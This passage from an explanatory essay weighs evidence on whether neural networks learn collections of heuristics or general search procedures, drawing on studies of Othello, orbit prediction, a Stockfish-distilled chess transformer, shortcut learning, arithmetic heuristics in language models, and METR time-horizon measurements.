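They also tested networks trained on Othello. They fine-tuned each network on 100 examples whose labels were random but depended only on the board, then checked whether it gave the same label to games that had reached the same board. The networks did this poorly. They tended to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves, which their original training had not required them to tell apart.

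But the networks had learned a good deal about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to report which colour had more discs, one pretrained to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. So the test with 100 examples shows only that the board does not dominate how these networks learn new tasks, and they may still have a model of it.

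The failure on orbits also depends on the set-up. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues point out in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the network each bin as an unrelated symbol. The network had to learn which bins were adjacent, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as numbers, added noise to the past positions during training, and varied how many past positions the network could use.

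| Past positions available | Ellipse, as read by probes (R²) | Force, as read by probes (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Given a long history of positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler did. Given only two positions, it seems to compute the force, as Newton did. The evidence comes from probes on simplified data, so it doesn't prove that the networks use these quantities. But neither method is a set of local rules, and small changes to the set-up were enough to produce both methods.

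The ellipse method also predicted long stretches of orbit more accurately, because it is less sensitive to noise. Training a network only to predict orbits therefore did not favour Newton's law, even though the law is short and applies to far more than orbits. Training for accurate prediction can produce a procedure that works throughout the task but is useless for anything else.

### Chess judgement copied from an engine

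Chess is a harder test for the heuristics view, since long calculations can decide a game. Ruoss and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on evaluations by the engine Stockfish. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. It can't have memorised the puzzles, because only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data.

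Much of the network's strength comes from stored judgement. Stockfish produced the 15.3 billion evaluations in the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing time, and training compressed them into weights that the network can quickly apply to a new position. In this sense, computation during training replaced search during the game, a possibility included in the 2019 argument about optimization power.

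The replacement is only partial. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included systems with and without a search program:

| System | Rating without a search program | Rating with one |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2299 | 2711 (Stockfish, its teacher) |

By the standard rating formula, the transformer, rated 412 points below its teacher, would score about 9% against it. Roughly doubling the network's size, from 136 million to 270 million parameters, added only 40 rating points, with an uncertainty of about 15 on each rating. If every further doubling added as much, closing the gap would take about ten doublings, or a network roughly 1,000 times larger.

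As with Leela's network, playing well without a search program doesn't rule out look-ahead inside the network. The training target was the outcome of a search, and following a few likely moves may be an efficient way to predict it. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that their network has learned an approximate version of Stockfish's algorithm, but the network's outputs alone can't confirm that.

By the middle definition, the whole system described as "without search" does search, though only one move deep. The network receives a position and one legal move, and estimates the chance of winning after that move. An ordinary program runs the network on every legal move, typically about 30, and plays the one with the highest estimate.

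### When simplicity favours the wrong rule

Simplicity bias can push networks towards heuristics rather than search, contrary to the compression argument. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a simple feature that predicts the answer in its training data but not in general. When "go to the corner" and "find the cheese" earn the same reward, simplicity bias favours whichever is simpler, and a stronger bias favours it more.

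Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, make a formal version of this argument for language models that earn rewards for correct final answers. Suppose a shortcut predicts the reward so well in training that real reasoning adds nothing, and suppose it is also much easier to learn. Training then tends to settle on the shortcut. On a broader range of problems, the average loss is at least

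(1 − η) × δ

where η is the share of problem types on which the shortcut works and δ is the lowest average loss on the rest. With η = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the loss can't fall below 0.05, however many examples the model sees. More examples of the same types leave η unchanged.

This argument depends mostly on the assumption that shortcuts are much easier to learn, which won't hold for every task. Still, it explains why a large training set may not be varied. Chen and colleagues propose rewarding correct intermediate steps, since a shortcut that jumps to the answer can't produce them reliably.

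Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks on which the bias is harmful. They used an automatic procedure to choose the activation function, the fixed function inside each neuron. The procedure trained a network with one activation function, measured performance on held-out data, adjusted the function and started again from new random weights. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples.

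For sorting images into classes, the procedure improved little on ReLU, and one of the functions it produced closely resembled another already in wide use. When the networks instead had to output the class of the same images as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, those with a learned σ were clearly more accurate than those with ReLU, and they computed more complex functions.

Ordinary networks also often did worse than decision trees on 16 real-world tabular data sets, and a learned σ closed the gap. A decision tree is a collection of rules, such as "if the day is Sunday, predict fewer sales", so the bias in standard networks can work against sharp heuristics as well as exact procedures. On tasks that normally produce grokking, a suitable σ removed the delay before generalization, which suggests that a mismatch between the network and the task was partly responsible.

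The experiments mostly used small networks and measured complexity by smoothness rather than code length. Within those limits, the results make it hard to say that simplicity bias favours either side in general, because some tasks have a smooth shortcut and an irregular correct rule.

### Whether heuristics are a passing stage

Defenders of the compression argument can reply that networks learn heuristics early and that more training or more data would replace them, as in grokking. Nikankin and colleagues tested part of this reply on copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. The model already used heuristics at step 23,000 of 143,000, in the earliest copy that was reasonably good at arithmetic, and the final set formed gradually after that. At every stage, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, so there was no sign that the heuristics had replaced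 another method or were being replaced by one.

But Pythia's final version got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, so we can't learn from it what happens in a network that masters arithmetic. Llama3-70B got 97% of additions and 99% of subtractions right, and its results in the tests for heuristics were similar. A network can evidently become accurate without abandoning heuristics, though a still larger network, or one trained for much longer, might abandon them.

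In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared the predictions of over 1,400 saved models on ordinary text with three simple quantities: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words in the training text, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it. Together, these quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that the models gave to words.

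This only weakly supports heuristics, because any good predictor of text, including one that reasoned carefully, would agree with word statistics most of the time. The few percent of cases where they disagree could include most of the words that depend on reasoning. The changes during training are better evidence. Models first came to match the frequencies of single words, then those of longer and longer sequences. Larger models, up to 12 billion parameters, moved further from the simplest statistics. That fits the idea that cruder heuristics are a stage, but either better heuristics or a general procedure could replace them.

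Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of those times, without saying that these ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor. Since Newton's law appears throughout their training text, the result suggests that a model can have a general law available and still fail to apply it when the prompt doesn't call for it. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may do better.

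### General procedures beside the rules, or hidden in them

A network may contain both heuristics and more general algorithms. In Leela's chess network, for example, learned preferences can override a correct look-ahead. In larger language models, the two may operate at different levels. A model could write out a long subtraction digit by digit, which is a fully general procedure, while using heuristics to produce each digit. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that treat a number such as 226 as a single token and answer immediately, so those models could not use this procedure. The researchers accept that models that split numbers into digits might work differently.

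An analysis might also find heuristics because it looks at one neuron at a time. A researcher who examined each neuron of a clock-arithmetic network separately might describe the neurons as rules about remainders and miss the rotation algorithm that connects them. Other researchers have found similar periodic features in language models that do addition. Nikankin and colleagues regard these features as one part of a wider collection of heuristics.

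Othello gives a precise example of structure that such a list can hide. In the later layers, many neurons respond to particular lines of discs that make a particular move legal. Across the board there are 1,036 such patterns, which looks like a very large collection of heuristics. Yet all of them follow from the single rule about trapping a line of discs:

1. From a corner, a line can run in three directions.
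2. In each direction, the player can trap between one and six discs, which gives 3 × 6 = 18 patterns.
3. Counting the same way from all 64 squares gives exactly 1,036.

A programmer would write the rule once and loop over squares, directions and distances, but a network that can't reuse its weights across squares has to store many of the cases separately. That list of cases is long by the measure the compression argument depends on, even though the function is simple.

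The network may also use local rules because its depth is limited. The obvious exact method updates the board after each move, which can take up to 60 sequential steps, while the network has eight layers. If the network uses heuristics because an exact procedure doesn't fit in eight layers, the result is weak evidence about what training would produce in a network that could run one.

Gaps in the rules are one way to tell whether a network learned them separately or whether they are the written-out cases of an exact algorithm. If they come from an algorithm, each should apply wherever the algorithm requires it. In Llama3-8B, some neurons failed to respond to prompts that their rule covers, which looks more like rules learned separately. The Othello patterns are a better candidate for hidden structure. Neurons in three layers matched about 75% of the 1,036 patterns at a strict standard, and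 neurons matched about 91% at a looser one.

### What performance on long tasks can show

Networks are improving quickly at long tasks, where one might expect networks that rely on heuristics to fail because small errors build up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. On mostly software tasks, this length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

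This is strong evidence against a simple version of the heuristics view, in which models follow unreliable rules and never correct themselves. Suppose that every step of a task fails independently with probability e, and that one failure ruins the task. A model then succeeds half the time on tasks of about

n ≈ 0.69 / e steps

With an error rate of 5%, it would complete only about 14 steps. If an hour of work takes 50 steps (an invented figure), a 27-hour task takes 1,350 steps, and the error rate must be about 0.05%. The models must either make very few mistakes or find and fix many of them.

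Under the same formula, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a network can complete, whether the improvement comes from better heuristics, better planning or more careful checking. The growth therefore isn't evidence of a new kind of mechanism. An exponential trend could continue for years with the same mix of methods inside the network.

The systems also write out their reasoning over many thousands of forward passes. Even if each pass only applies heuristics, the systems can search in text by trying an approach, reading the result of a test and trying another. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several measures of capability began to improve faster around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. That suggests written reasoning contributed to the gains, although training changed in other ways at the same time.

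Progress is less even on tasks without a clear right answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both views could explain these results. A defender of the heuristics view might say that the models' rules are weak where training gave little feedback, but a planner would have the same difficulty because it can't choose well between options it hasn't learned to evaluate.

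METR's measurements do not separate what a model can do in one forward pass from what it can do by writing. To separate them, researchers would have to limit how much the model writes, as Xu and colleagues did in their work on paths through graphs, or examine its activations.
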